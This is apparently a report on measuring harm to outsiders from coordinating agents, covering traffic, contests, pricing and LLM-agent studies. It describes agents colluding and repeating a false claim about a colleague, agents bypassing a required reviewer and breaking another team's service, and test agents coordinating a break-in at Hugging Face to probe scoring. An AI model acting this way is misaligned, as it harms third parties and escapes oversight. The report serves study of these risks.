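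Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler introduced a measure for this in 2006, the "price of collusion". Huang's *Collusion in Atomic Splittable Routing Games* describes it as the worst-case ratio of total cost at equilibrium after players form coalitions to total cost at equilibrium before. A value above 1 means coordination can make the players as a whole worse off, and in general the ratio has no upper limit. But total cost includes the coalition's own cost, so the measure has the same drawback as total surplus. In the town with the private road, total travel time rises by only 3%, while the commuters' travel time rises by 12.5%.

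Wan (2012), in *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games*, proves a general result for separate roads that link the same two places. If drivers who each have a negligible effect on traffic form coalitions, and each coalition minimises its members' total travel time, everyone's travel time falls. Drivers outside the coalitions do best, and smaller coalitions do better than larger ones, so members have a reason to leave. Wan assumes that every road slows down as traffic grows. The bypass above does not, but the outcome is the same. A van driver who quit the fleet could take the main road every day and save 3 minutes on average. If many did so, Wan's result implies that the other drivers' trips would get longer again.

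Huang's own findings seem to contradict this, because coalitions raise total delay in one case with only three parallel roads, but the two results use different baselines. Wan starts with individual drivers, while Huang starts with players that already control much of the traffic, such as freight companies, and lets some of them merge. For networks with a single start and destination, Huang shows that a merger will not raise total delay if two conditions hold. The delay on each road must increase linearly with its traffic, and the network must be "well-designed", which means that when total traffic increases, the best routing never takes traffic off any road. If either condition fails, a merger can raise total delay. A town therefore could not use Wan's theorem to justify letting its two largest delivery companies merge, because the theorem starts with individual drivers. Nor could it use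 Huang's result to show that commuters would benefit, because that result covers only total delay.

### Automated vehicles among human drivers

Automated vehicles have made these questions more practical, because a single controller could choose routes for thousands of cars. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* (2025) classifies fleets by the weights their controllers give to the fleet's own travel time and to human drivers' travel time. A selfish fleet minimises only its own travel time, an altruistic fleet minimises only human drivers' travel time, a social fleet minimises the sum of the two, and a malicious fleet tries to maximise human drivers' travel time.

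These names describe aims. Both dispatchers above are selfish in this sense, yet one saved other drivers 6 minutes and the other delayed them by 2.5 minutes. Altruistic aims do not guarantee a benefit either. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026) derives conditions on roads and costs under which altruistic vehicles lower total travel cost, raise it or leave it unchanged. It also finds that altruistic vehicles choosing their own routes reach the same equilibrium as a centrally managed fleet if travel times are convex (each extra vehicle adds at least as much delay as the one before). In that case, central coordination itself has no effect on third parties.

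In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,200 drivers in Csömör, a small town in Hungary. They replaced about a third of the drivers with automated vehicles and tested six kinds of behaviour, from altruistic to malicious. The vehicles cut their own travel times by up to 5%, and the effect on human drivers varied with the behaviour. Whenever the vehicles' goals included their own travel time, they ended up faster than the humans. This gap alone does not show that the humans were made worse off, since they may have become faster too. Judging that requires comparing the humans' travel times with those for the same trips before the change.

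Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, using a simulation of 1,035 vehicles in the German city of Ingolstadt. The human drivers spent 300 simulated days settling on their routes. Then 40% of them switched to automated vehicles, which were trained for another 10,000 days to minimise their own travel times. The automated trips became 3.74% faster, and the remaining human drivers' trips became 1.66% slower, or about 20 seconds on a 20-minute journey. Average travel time for everyone fell by 0.50%. The change is therefore slightly beneficial if one counts all road users and slightly harmful if one counts only the remaining human drivers.

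It is less clear that coordination caused this harm. Each vehicle learned separately, so the simulation compares traffic with and without automated vehicles, not coordinated vehicles with uncoordinated ones. The simulation also stopped the human drivers from learning once the automated vehicles arrived. Real drivers who kept encountering these vehicles would try other routes and might recover some of the lost time. Akman and colleagues did let their human drivers start learning again.

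Psarou and colleagues then made each vehicle take account of others. They reran the day without the vehicle and added up how much time everyone else would have saved, which they call its marginal cost. The vehicle's reward became

−(own travel time) − β × (marginal cost),

where β is the weight on other people's delays. With β = 0.1, the human drivers' loss shrank from 1.66% to 1.06%, the automated vehicles' gain grew slightly to 3.79%, and the average for everyone improved by 0.88%.

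Larger weights worked less well. At β = 0.2, human drivers gained another 0.1 percentage points, but the automated vehicles lost 1.3 and the average for everyone fell by 0.5. This is surprising, because at β = 1 a vehicle's reward rises exactly when total travel time falls, so moving β towards 1 ought to reduce the total. The vehicles probably had trouble learning because, at higher weights, a vehicle's reward depends more on the delays of a thousand others, and most of those delays have little to do with the route it chose.

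Vehicles that make room for others can also end up with worse trips themselves, as the vans on the bypass did. When Psarou and colleagues gave the social reward only to the 10% of automated vehicles whose routes affected traffic most, those vehicles became 0.18% slower, while the selfish ones became 4.21% faster.

### Coalitions that compete with outsiders

Unlike drivers, who only get in each other's way, some agents compete for something that only one of them can have. In such a contest, a coalition helps outsiders in one way and harms them in another.

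Suppose three charities apply for a grant of 90,000 euros, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spent on preparing bids. At the Nash equilibrium, each spends 20,000 and has an expected net gain of 10,000. If two of them submit a joint bid, each side spends 22,500 and has an expected net gain of 22,500. The third charity is 12,500 better off because it faces one rival instead of two, while the partners together are only 2,500 better off than if they had bid separately. The people the charities serve also benefit, since total spending on bids falls from 60,000 to 45,000.

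The partners may also write a better bid together than either could alone. If each euro they spend counts as k euros in the contest, the third charity's expected gain is 90,000/(1 + k)² euros. At k = 2 this is 10,000 euros, the same as before the partnership, so the joint bid is neutral for the third charity. At k = 3 it falls to 5,625 euros, so the joint bid is harmful.

The partners help the outsider when they stop competing with each other, but hurt it when they pool their abilities. In the earlier three-seller market, the third seller gained because the other two only cut their output. If coordinating had also made them much more efficient, they could have taken its customers.

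### Helping one's own group without hurting another

People who join a group effort that harms outsiders may want to hurt them, or may only want to help their own side. In most conflicts these motives can't be told apart, because the same action helps the group and harms outsiders. *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict* (Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv, 2008) presents a game that separates the two motives.

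The game has two groups of three people. Each player gets ten tokens and can keep each one for two units or put it into one of two pools. A token in the first pool gives one unit to every member of the player's own group, including the player. A token in the second pool does the same but also takes one unit from every member of the other group. With either pool, the player loses one unit per token and each teammate gains one, so a player who contributes is choosing between what this report calls neutral and harmful cooperation.

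Players put almost all their contributions into the neutral pool. When group members could talk beforehand, they contributed more to that pool but not to the harmful one. That they cooperated better without becoming more hostile is encouraging for Dafoe and colleagues' hypothesis that better cooperation does more good than harm. But the game let players help their group just as much through the neutral pool as through the harmful one. The duopolists have no such option if the only way to raise their profits is to sell less.

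*Parochial Versus Universal Cooperation* (Aaldering and Böhm, 2020) extends a game with two pools, one neutral and one harmful to the other group, by adding a third that benefits both groups. This makes a neutral choice more informative, because a player who makes it has turned down a chance to help the other group. In the two-pool game, that player may have been willing to help but had no way to do so.

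### AI agents that share a task

Researchers who study language-model agents usually measure harm by how well the agents do their jobs. *Colosseum* sets teams of agents tasks such as moving patients between hospitals, assigning software work and scheduling meetings. Team members are supposed to pursue the same goal, and *Colosseum* tests what happens when some of them form a coalition.

An agent's regret in these tests is how much more it could have earned by changing its own choice while everyone else's stayed the same. The "coalition advantage" is the average regret of agents outside the coalition minus that of agents inside. When two agents with ordinary instructions got a private channel, the coalition advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models tested. This is weak evidence of an effect, since 11 or more increases would occur by chance about a third of the time (derivation). When the researchers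 also told the two agents to maximise their joint reward, it rose for 15 of the 19, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

Even a clear rise in coalition advantage would not prove that anyone else was harmed. Suppose every agent starts with a regret of 0.3. If the coalition members reduce theirs to 0.1, the advantage rises from 0 to 0.2, although the others are no worse off. If the members stay at 0.3 and the others' regret rises to 0.5, the advantage is also 0.2.

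The measure can also miss harm altogether. Suppose an agent would normally earn 10 points, but a coalition takes all the good tasks and the best one left is worth 4. The agent takes that task, so its regret is zero even though it has lost 6 points. One can see the loss only by comparing the agent's score with what it would have earned without the coalition.

The team's total score has a different weakness, which is that it can hide losses to individual members. In the hospital test, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources usually gained an advantage, while the team as a whole did about as well as without a coalition. In the meeting test, several agents repeated a false claim that one colleague was away all week. The others believed the claim more when more agents repeated it, but the team's total score often changed comparatively little. A manager who looked only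 at the total could easily overlook the colleague's loss, which would show up under a worst-off criterion.

Zeng and Rudzicz studied agents that have no common goal but depend on a common resource. In their version of the game Cleanup, four agents collect apples from an orchard, and the apples stop growing if nobody cleans the nearby river. An agent can also freeze a neighbour for five steps. Two of the agents could form a secret alliance and get either a private channel or strategic hints. Once they did, their scores kept rising while the other two agents' scores levelled off.

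Zeng and Rudzicz also calculated how equally the agents shared the rewards. Their index is 1 when all agents have the same score, and it would be 0.5 if two of the four agents split everything between them (derivation). After 20 games, it was 0.937 without secret tools, 0.670 with the channel and 0.786 with the hints. The difference between the channel and the hints may be partly due to timing, because the index uses scores from all 20 games, and agents had the channel from game 5 but the hints only from game 10.

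Inequality can also rise without anyone being harmed. If all four agents had 10 points and two of them then earned another 10 without affecting anyone, the index would fall to 0.833. The levelling-off is better evidence of harm, since the agents outside the alliance stopped earning and nothing similar happened in the games without tools. Those agents also almost stopped cleaning the river and freezing others, as one would expect if the allies kept freezing them. The tests used four small models and three repetitions, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

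### Favours that bypass a reviewer

The agents in these tests mostly sought their own advantage. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studied agents that were only being kind. Two agents worked on separate tasks in a shared set of software files, and each could edit only its own. An agent that needed a change to the other's file had to ask a reviewer. After two practice tasks the reviewer became unavailable, and the researchers watched whether the file's owner would make the change anyway, which they call a favour. Neither agent was told to help the other or rewarded for doing so.

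The researchers tested four models, and the agents did at least one favour in 58.8% of the runs. About half of the favours came from an owner who saw a request addressed to the reviewer and dealt with it without being asked.

Some tasks were traps, in which the obvious change would break an absent team's service but a safe alternative existed. Of the favours agents completed on these tasks, 43.7% harmed the absent team. The researchers identified harm by undoing only the favour and checking whether the service worked again, which is the counterfactual comparison discussed earlier.

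Choudhury and colleagues' formal definition compares the moments just before and just after a change, so its baseline is the status quo. A favour counts as harmful if it leaves anyone other than its recipient worse off, however much others gain. All other favours count as "safe", whether they are neutral or beneficial.

They also classify the opportunity to do a favour as benign if every way of doing it is safe, conflicting if every way is harmful, and avoidable if some ways are safe and others harmful. This is useful for assigning blame, because an agent in a conflicting situation has to choose between its colleague and the third party, while one in an avoidable situation can help its colleague without harming the third party.

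The agents could have avoided the trap in every task, so they had much the same choice as the people with the two pools, but they chose the harmful option far more often. The people knew which pool would hurt the other group, whereas nobody had told the agents that the absent team relied on the file. The agents' high rate of harm is therefore a sign of ignorance or carelessness, and only weak evidence of ill will. Care seems to reduce the harm. Favours by Claude Sonnet 5.5 harmed the absent team at most 1.4% of the time, compared with up to 75.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

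Every one of these favours is harmful under a breach criterion, because the organisation had decided that a reviewer must see such changes. None breaches the rules on file access, because the agents edited only their own files, so an analyst who uses this criterion has to say which rule is meant. More than half of the favours on trap tasks were harmless when judged by the absent team's welfare. The choice between the breach and welfare criteria can determine whether a remedy counts as working, as further tests with one OpenAI model show. All the tasks in these tests were traps, and the last column is derived.

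| What the researchers changed | Tasks with a favour | Share of favours that did harm | Harmful favours per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34 |
| Penalty for harming the absent team | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17 |
| Error reports listing the files edited | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21 |
| Error reports identifying the faulty change | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18 |

Error reports that identified the faulty change nearly halved the number of harmful favours, but the agents bypassed the reviewer more often. This result would please the absent team but not whoever introduced the review. Instructing the agents to send requests only to the reviewer had roughly the opposite effect. It cut favours from 86% of tasks to 61%, but about 44% of the favours on trap tasks still did harm.

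There is a good argument for counting the breach even when a favour turns out to be harmless. An organisation usually introduces a review because it cannot predict which changes will cause damage. If agents skip the review whenever they feel sure, it no longer protects anyone when they are wrong. But the reviewer here was unavailable, and an agent that kept to the rule left its colleague unable to finish. Someone who values the review only for the damage it prevents would want to weigh that protection against the unfinished work.

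### Access without permission

A breach criterion gives a clear result for the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, whereas a sum of gains and losses would be hard to calculate. Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July.

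The agents had been taking a test of their computer security skills, and each was supposed to work alone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a *Brief independent investigation* of their behaviour in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

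Neither a welfare test nor a breach criterion depends on whether the agents gained anything, which is unclear. A welfare test needs a figure for Hugging Face's loss, which might include staff time, repairs and damaged trust. Under the breach criterion, it is enough that the agents entered a company's systems without its permission.

Permission can determine whether an action wrongs someone, even when the effects are the same. Companies often pay security experts to break into their systems and report the weaknesses they find. If uninvited intruders did the same things and sent the same report, the company would have the same information and the same repairs to make. Both break-ins might count as beneficial if we only sum their effects. Most people would still say that the intruders wronged the company, because it was entitled to decide who could enter its systems.

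## Measuring the effect and setting the limits of the neutral class

In the examples with the two sellers, a formula gave the buyers' surplus exactly. Elsewhere an analyst has to estimate both w(a) and w0, and both estimates contain errors. The procedure has four steps:

1. Observe or simulate the agents' coordinated play and record how third parties fare.
2. Obtain the baseline, either by rerunning the same situation without coordination or by calculating what would happen without it.
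3. Subtract the baseline from the first result and calculate an interval that shows how uncertain the difference is.
4. Compare the interval with the neutral band and assign a class, or the label "undetermined".

In Affonso's simulated marketplace, consumer surplus was 0.112 lower when the platform and the sellers learned than under honest ranking. Across 100 runs of each kind, individual runs typically differed from their average by 0.020 with learning and 0.002 with honest ranking. The standard error of the difference, which is its typical error due to chance, is therefore about 0.002. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side of the estimate, from −0.115 to −0.109 (derivation). The outcome is therefore harmful if the neutral band extends less than 0.109 below zero.

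Such an interval measures only the random variation between simulation runs. It would be just as narrow if real AI shoppers had none of the biases that Affonso gave the simulated shopper.

The interval also depends on what counts as one observation. In *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?*, Tadigotla (2026) simulated two sellers of AI services that learn their prices by trial and error. The tests covered 1.92 million periods, but a market's price in one period is usually close to its price in the period before, so Tadigotla treated each of the 60 markets in a condition as a single observation. Treating each market's 950 measured periods as separate observations could have made the intervals about thirty times too narrow (derivation). Tadigotla also used the same 60 random seeds, which fix a simulation's chance events, in every condition. Comparing runs that share a seed removes some of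 the random variation.

*Colosseum* likewise runs each task with and without a private channel between two agents, using the same seeds. Removing the channel takes away both the agents' secrecy and some of their capacity to communicate, so the comparison can't show which of the two matters.

### Consumer surplus when products differ

The two sellers' goods are identical, so consumer surplus is the area of a triangle. Pricing simulations often use logit demand instead, in which products differ and each buyer has random tastes. Product i is worth v_i on average and costs p_i. Each buyer adds a random amount to the value of every option, including buying nothing, and picks the best one. If μ (mu) measures how much tastes vary, the average surplus per potential buyer is

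CS = μ × ln(1 + e^((v1 − p1)/μ) + e^((v2 − p2)/μ)).

In this log-sum formula, the 1 stands for buying nothing, and each of the other terms grows with the appeal of one product. When one price rises, CS falls by less than the price increase, because some buyers never wanted that product and others can switch.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) uses such a market with 100 potential buyers, v = 2 and μ = 1/4. At the Nash equilibrium, both prices are 1.473. Each exponential term is then 8.23, the sum in brackets is 17.46 and its logarithm is 2.86, so the 100 buyers have a total surplus of 71.5. At 1.925, the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit, the surplus is 32.7. A full cartel would therefore cost the buyers 38.8 per period.

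Only differences between such figures are meaningful. *A Strategic Freight Market Model for Liner Shipping* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to the value of every option, including buying nothing, changes nobody's choice but shifts the surplus. If every option in Bichler and colleagues' market were worth one unit more, the surplus would be 171.5 at the Nash equilibrium and 132.7 under the cartel (derivation). The loss would still be 38.8, but it would be 23% of the baseline instead of 54%. A neutral band of "5% of consumer surplus" is therefore arbitrary under logit demand. A band set in money per buyer or as a share of buyers' spending is better.

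The formula also assumes that random tastes follow one particular distribution. *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* (2024) derives a more complicated formula for a different distribution. A more serious assumption is that people choose what is good for them. Affonso's biased AI shopper gives higher scores to products at the top of the list, so a log-sum of its scores would count that position as a benefit to the consumer. Affonso's own measure, quality minus price, does not include position.

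### Proxies for welfare

Economists do not observe what buyers in real markets would have been willing to pay, but they can often estimate it. Market-level data on prices, quantities and product characteristics can be enough to estimate a change in total consumer surplus, according to *Linear Demand Systems are Consistent with Discrete Choice* (2026), but they do not show which buyers lost.

If even those data are missing, the analyst needs a proxy, a quantity that is easier to measure and changes with w. The study of German petrol stations used margins over the wholesale price. Outside markets, the proxy can be travel times or the drop in a team's score compared with its normal operation.

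A proxy that works in one market may fail in another. Bichler and colleagues also simulated a market for identical goods, where the buyers' share of the surplus depends only on the price, so price is a perfect proxy for it. In Affonso's marketplace, the biased agent buys cheaper, worse products, and the average price paid falls by about 0.04 (derivation). An analyst who tracked only prices would wrongly conclude that consumers had gained.

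Agents' messages to each other are not a good proxy either. In *Colosseum*, a language model rated the agents' messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. Across 19 models, adding the private channel raised this score by 0.51, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.71. The coalition's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval, from −0.52 to 1.19, includes zero.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean neutral

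*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains that a study may fail to find a statistically significant difference, meaning one larger than chance alone would usually produce, because it was too small to detect the effect. Analysts often mistakenly treat a non-significant difference as zero. If such a result were enough to establish neutrality, a cartel could appear harmless by commissioning a very small study.

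Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The analyst fixes the neutral band first, assumes that the effect lies outside it, and calls the joint action neutral only if the data rule that out. The usual method consists of two one-sided tests. One tries to rule out a loss of ε or more, the other a gain of ε or more, and each has at most a 5% chance of doing so wrongly. Passing both is the same as having a 90% interval that lies entirely inside the band. (The figure is 90% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.)

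An equivalence test alone has only two outcomes, as *REACT to NHST* (2023) notes, and failing it does not prove harm. *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) places practically significant harm and benefit on either side of the band, and *Conditional Equivalence Testing* (2017) includes an inconclusive result. Combining these ideas, a joint action is

- harmful if the whole interval lies below −ε,
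- beneficial if the whole interval lies above ε,
- neutral if the whole interval lies between −ε and ε,
- undetermined in all other cases.

The table applies this rule to five invented estimates of the effect on the two sellers' buyers, with a band of ±0.03 (derivation).

| Estimate | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.010 | 0.010 | −0.026 to 0.006 | no | neutral |
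| −0.010 | 0.020 | −0.043 to 0.023 | no | undetermined |
| −0.010 | 0.002 | −0.013 to −0.007 | yes | neutral |
| −0.040 | 0.010 | −0.056 to −0.024 | yes | undetermined |
| −0.097 | 0.020 | −0.130 to −0.064 | yes | harmful |

Someone who relied on significance would call the first two cases neutral, but in the second the buyers may have lost as much as 0.043. In the third case the loss is almost certainly real but too small to matter. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* illustrates this with two imaginary trials of a reading app. One has 100 pupils per group and a gain of 0.30 standard deviations, and the other has 10,000 per group and a gain of 0.03. The results are equally significant, but only the large trial shows that the gain is too small to be worth paying for.

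The interval can be informative even when a case is undetermined. The interval in the fourth row leaves little doubt that the buyers lost something, and the one in the second row rules out any gain above the band. An analyst should therefore publish the interval along with the label.

Tadigotla's main test, for example, was whether out-of-date information about a rival's price affects buyers differently when sellers can change their own prices less often. The estimate is close to zero (−0.0003, with a 95% interval from −0.040 to 0.039), but Tadigotla writes that it "does not establish equivalence". The 90% interval is roughly −0.034 to 0.033, so the effect would be undetermined with a neutral band of ±0.03 and neutral with one of ±0.04. If the estimate stayed the same, about 76 markets instead of 60 would be enough to classify the effect as neutral with the ±0.03 band, and about 700 with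 a band of ±0.01 (derivation). The same simulation clearly shows that buyers were worse off in every condition than at the one-period Nash equilibrium, with average losses between 0.123 and 0.333.

Halving the standard error takes about four times as many runs. The analyst should decide the number of runs in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks right makes errors more likely. In a simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, checking the data up to 100 times and stopping at the first significant result produced a false positive in 37.6% of studies.

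Searching through many groups or models causes a similar problem. If an analyst tests 20 groups of third parties that a joint action did not affect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant effect. *Colosseum* tested 19 models, then picked one that had shown a large coalition advantage and increased its runs from 10 seeds to 50. The model's advantage rose by 2.18, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 4.30. *Colosseum* rightly calls this result exploratory, because the 50 seeds seem to include the 10 that made the model stand out.

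### Choosing the width of the band

The neutral band only needs to reflect how large an effect people are prepared to disregard, because the interval around the estimate already allows for imprecise measurement. If the band were also widened for noisy data, a joint action could be classed as neutral just because its effect was poorly measured. If the band had zero width, no noisy estimate could show that a joint action is neutral, because an interval cannot fit inside a single point.

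The width of the neutral band can change how a joint action is classified. Five of the sellers' nine joint actions are harmful when the band is zero, and three are harmful when it is ±0.03. At ±0.06, only the agreement to sell 1/4 each is still harmful, and the other eight are neutral. At ±0.10, all nine are neutral.

Analysts should therefore choose and justify the band before they see the data. However, *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) notes that the people concerned generally do not agree on where the limits should be. Analysts can help them by also reporting the width at which the result would change. For example, the first case in the table above is neutral with any ε above 0.026.

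What competition authorities regard as a small price rise can help set the width of the neutral band. To decide which products belong to one market, they ask whether a single seller of all of them could profitably raise the price by a "small but significant" amount, usually 5% to 10%. The test measures how easily buyers can switch, so it doesn't establish that a 5% overcharge is acceptable. In the duopoly, a price 5% above the Nash level costs buyers 0.011, and one 10% above costs them 0.022. The illustrative band of ±0.03 allows a price rise of 14%, which is more than many buyers would accept. With a band of ±0.011, the first case in the table would be undetermined.

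The European Commission's De Minimis Notice of 2014 generally treats an agreement between competitors as too minor to restrict competition appreciably if their combined market share is at most 10%. But it does not protect agreements whose object is to fix prices or limit output, however small the firms are. This suggests that the width of the neutral band could depend on the kind of conduct. A wide band makes sense for joint research, which may well benefit buyers, but there is little reason to disregard even a small loss from an agreement that only raises prices.

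Small harms can also add up. Suppose the same buyers face 20 agreements, each with an estimated effect of −0.01 and a standard error of 0.02. With neutral limits of ±0.03, each agreement alone is undetermined. If the errors are independent, the total effect is −0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.347 to −0.053, so the 20 agreements together are harmful (derivation). Agreements that affect the same people should also be tested together. Otherwise, a group of firms could split one harmful agreement into many that each pass.

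An average can hide a severe loss to a few people. If a joint action makes one person in a thousand lose 20 units and leaves everyone else unaffected, the average effect is −0.02, which is within a neutral range of ±0.03. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) warns that an average can conceal very unequal effects and understate the welfare loss. The median can also hide such a loss, since it is zero whenever more than half the people are unaffected. One remedy is to add a separate limit on how much any individual or group may lose.

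Rare harm is even easier to miss. After 100 runs without an accident, the accident rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. If an accident would cause third parties a loss of 5 units, the expected loss per run could be as high as 0.15, five times the limit of the band. The standard error would not reveal this risk, because it is zero when all 100 results are identical. It would take about 500 runs without an accident to bring the possible expected loss down to 0.03 (derivation).

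### How measurement goes wrong

An estimate with a narrow interval can still measure the wrong thing, most simply by omitting some of the third parties. In the liner-shipping model, shippers who find sea freight too expensive can turn to an outside alternative. The model includes their loss but not the resources that the alternative uses, and it would also leave out people who live beside a busier road.

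When an analysis leaves out someone who loses, the omission sometimes shows up as an unexplained gain. If sellers gain from sharing a warehouse, for example, the gain must come from a real saving or from someone outside the calculation, such as the landlord. An analyst who tries to account for every gain will find many of these missing losers. The method does not detect people who breathe a factory's smoke, because their loss is not anyone's income.

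Delayed effects make the result depend on when the measurement stops. If established sellers jointly undercut a newcomer, buyers gain until the newcomer gives up and prices rise again. Measuring for longer can reveal such effects. When Affonso extended the runs from 20,000 to 100,000 rounds, the extra harm from the platform and the sellers learning together grew only slightly, from 19.7 to 21.8 percentage points, so stopping earlier had made little difference. *Colosseum*'s tasks end after a single round of decisions, so they can't be checked this way.

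Stopping early can also distort the baseline. Most of the standard learning programs that Bichler and colleagues tested eventually competed prices down almost to cost. But when no program in a market could calculate what its other prices would have earned, prices took a median of about 600,000 periods to fall that far. An analyst who stopped after a few thousand periods could mistake the high prices of the learning phase for normal competition.

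Coordination can also distort the baseline. Bichler and colleagues instructed their language-model agents to set prices independently and not to communicate with competitors. When both agents saw the full history of each other's prices, they still charged 1.91 on average, just below the price that maximizes joint profit, and left the buyers with a surplus of 33.7. If an analyst used this surplus as the baseline, a full cartel would appear to reduce the buyers' surplus by only 1.0 instead of 38.8.

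To test whether a baseline is at equilibrium, one can calculate how much each agent could gain by changing its own price alone. At equilibrium this gain is zero, but for these agents the combined gain was at least 13.7 per period. It fell to between 0.8 and 2.8 when the agents saw only a summary of past results and could not see the rival's price. The buyers' surplus then rose to between 57 and 66, much closer to the 71.5 at the Nash equilibrium but still too low. When the equilibrium is known, it is therefore a better baseline than a rerun without communication.

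Finally, agents may shift the harm to people whom nobody measures. Suppose the two sellers serve two identical towns, and an authority fines them for any loss to buyers in the first. They go back to selling 1/3 each there but keep selling 1/4 each in the second. The measured effect is zero, while buyers in the second town still lose 7/72. Unlike harm that is simply left out of the measurement, this kind can begin or grow because of the measurement. A warning sign is that the measured harm disappears while the sellers' profits stay above the competitive level, in this case by 2/72. The authority could choose at random which town to check each month, so the sellers wouldn't know where they could safely charge more.

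## Testing whether behaviour history can stand in for a welfare test

A history-based rule classifies agents by their past actions and payoffs. Platforms and regulators can often record these automatically, whereas a welfare test requires a list of third parties, a baseline and an estimate of what people lost. If harmful coordination always left a recognisable trace in the agents' behaviour, they could look for that trace instead of running a welfare test.

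The obvious trace to look for is the threat of punishment. Agents who coordinate usually have a reason to cheat, and a threat can keep them from doing so. Sivachandran and Paleja built a method for breaking up collusion around this idea and named it CURB, for "Collusion Unwinding via Reward shaping and Belief injection". CURB changes how programs learn, so that they stop punishing each other. (The figures for the sellers, toll owners and fishing companies in this section are derived.)

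### How CURB works

CURB starts from the simple penal code, a concept that the economist Dilip Abreu introduced in 1988. For two agents, a simple penal code consists of three courses of play: the agreed course and one punishment for each agent. If one agent alone departs from the course under way, both switch to that agent's punishment. If it departs from the punishment, the punishment starts again. If both depart at once, they carry on as before. The plan must also be an equilibrium at every point, which requires that

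gain from departing now ≤ loss from the punishment that follows.

The duopolists' plan to sell 1/4 each is a simple penal code if they punish any cheating with a one-period price war and the discount factor δ is at least 1/2. It is also a simple penal code if they punish cheating by returning permanently to 1/3 each and δ is at least 9/17. A penal code is trivial if the agreed course and the punishments for each firm are all the same, because a departure then has no consequences.

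To test whether agent j punishes agent i, CURB divides i's past actions into cooperation and defection. Strictly, an action is cooperation if it follows the agreed course and defection otherwise. Designers seldom know the agreed course, so Sivachandran and Paleja let them supply another rule, called a defection criterion. In their own tests, a price counts as defection if it is below the median of recent prices, and a quantity does if it is above the median.

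CURB then compares what j does after i cooperates with what j does after i defects, using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose seller 2 sells 1/4 in 90% of periods after seller 1 cooperated and in 60% after seller 1 defected, and sells 1/3 the rest of the time. Both probabilities differ by 0.3, so the distance is 0.3. The distance is 0 for a seller that ignores what the other did, and 1 for a seller that always sells 1/4 after cooperation and 1/3 after defection.

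The program receives a modified reward,

payoff − λ × distance,

where λ (lambda) is the strength of the penalty. The programs use Q-learning, a simple method in which each program keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run payoff from every action in every situation. Here the situation is what both agents did in the previous period. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate, and it corrects the estimate after seeing the result.

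The penalty alone could leave both programs charging the monopoly price whatever the other does. Belief injection is meant to prevent this. Every 100 periods, CURB adds five invented experiences to each program's records. In each one, the program defects, the others keep cooperating and nobody retaliates. The recorded profit is what the program would really have earned in such a period, so defection comes to look more attractive.

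### What the theorems guarantee

A threat deters an agent only if carrying it out would cost that agent something. The cost has to come from a change in the other agent's behaviour, and a small change in behaviour cannot cause a large change in payoff. Sivachandran and Paleja's Proposition 2 turns this into a lower limit on the distance. In any non-trivial penal code for two agents whose agreed course is not Nash play, the distance is at least

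d* = (1 − δ)Δ / (r_max − r_min),

where Δ is the defector's discounted loss from the punishment, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest payoffs possible in one period.

Suppose the duopolists can sell 1/4, 1/3 or 3/8, and threaten a permanent return to 1/3. The punishment lowers the defector's payoff by 1/72 per period, and payoffs range from 6/64 to 9/64. Dividing the loss by the width of that range gives a lower limit on the distance of 8/27, or about 0.30. The actual distance is 1, so CURB would easily detect this threat.

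According to Theorem 1, the only penal codes on which the programs can settle are trivial if λ is greater than

λ* = (r_max − r_min) / (d* − 2α),

where α is the largest share of actions that the defection criterion mislabels. This share has to be less than half of d*. The theorem assumes two agents with finitely many actions and payoffs within fixed limits. Each program's behaviour may depend on the recorded situation but not on the date, the agreed course may not involve chance, and the penalty must use the exact distance and not an estimate from a sample. For the duopolists, λ* is about 0.158 if every label is correct. That is more than the 0.125 each seller earns per period under the agreement.

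The theorem does not guarantee competitive prices. Sivachandran and Paleja note that the programs could still settle on something other than Nash play, as long as no program punishes another. Belief injection is meant to rule this out, but they have no proof that it does.

The proof also seems to have a gap. It compares a program that punishes with one that behaves the same way after defection as after cooperation. The second program avoids the penalty, so it does better overall if λ is large enough, and the proof concludes that Q-learning could not have settled on the first. But Q-learning compares actions, not whole policies. Once a program's habits are stable, the penalty is the same whichever action it takes next, as Sivachandran and Paleja's equations show. Subtracting the same amount from every estimate does not change which action has the highest one. So if the programs would settle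 on a penal code without the penalty, they can still settle on it with the penalty, however large λ is (derivation). The penalty may well break up threats while the programs are still learning and their habits are changing, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

### How well it performed in tests

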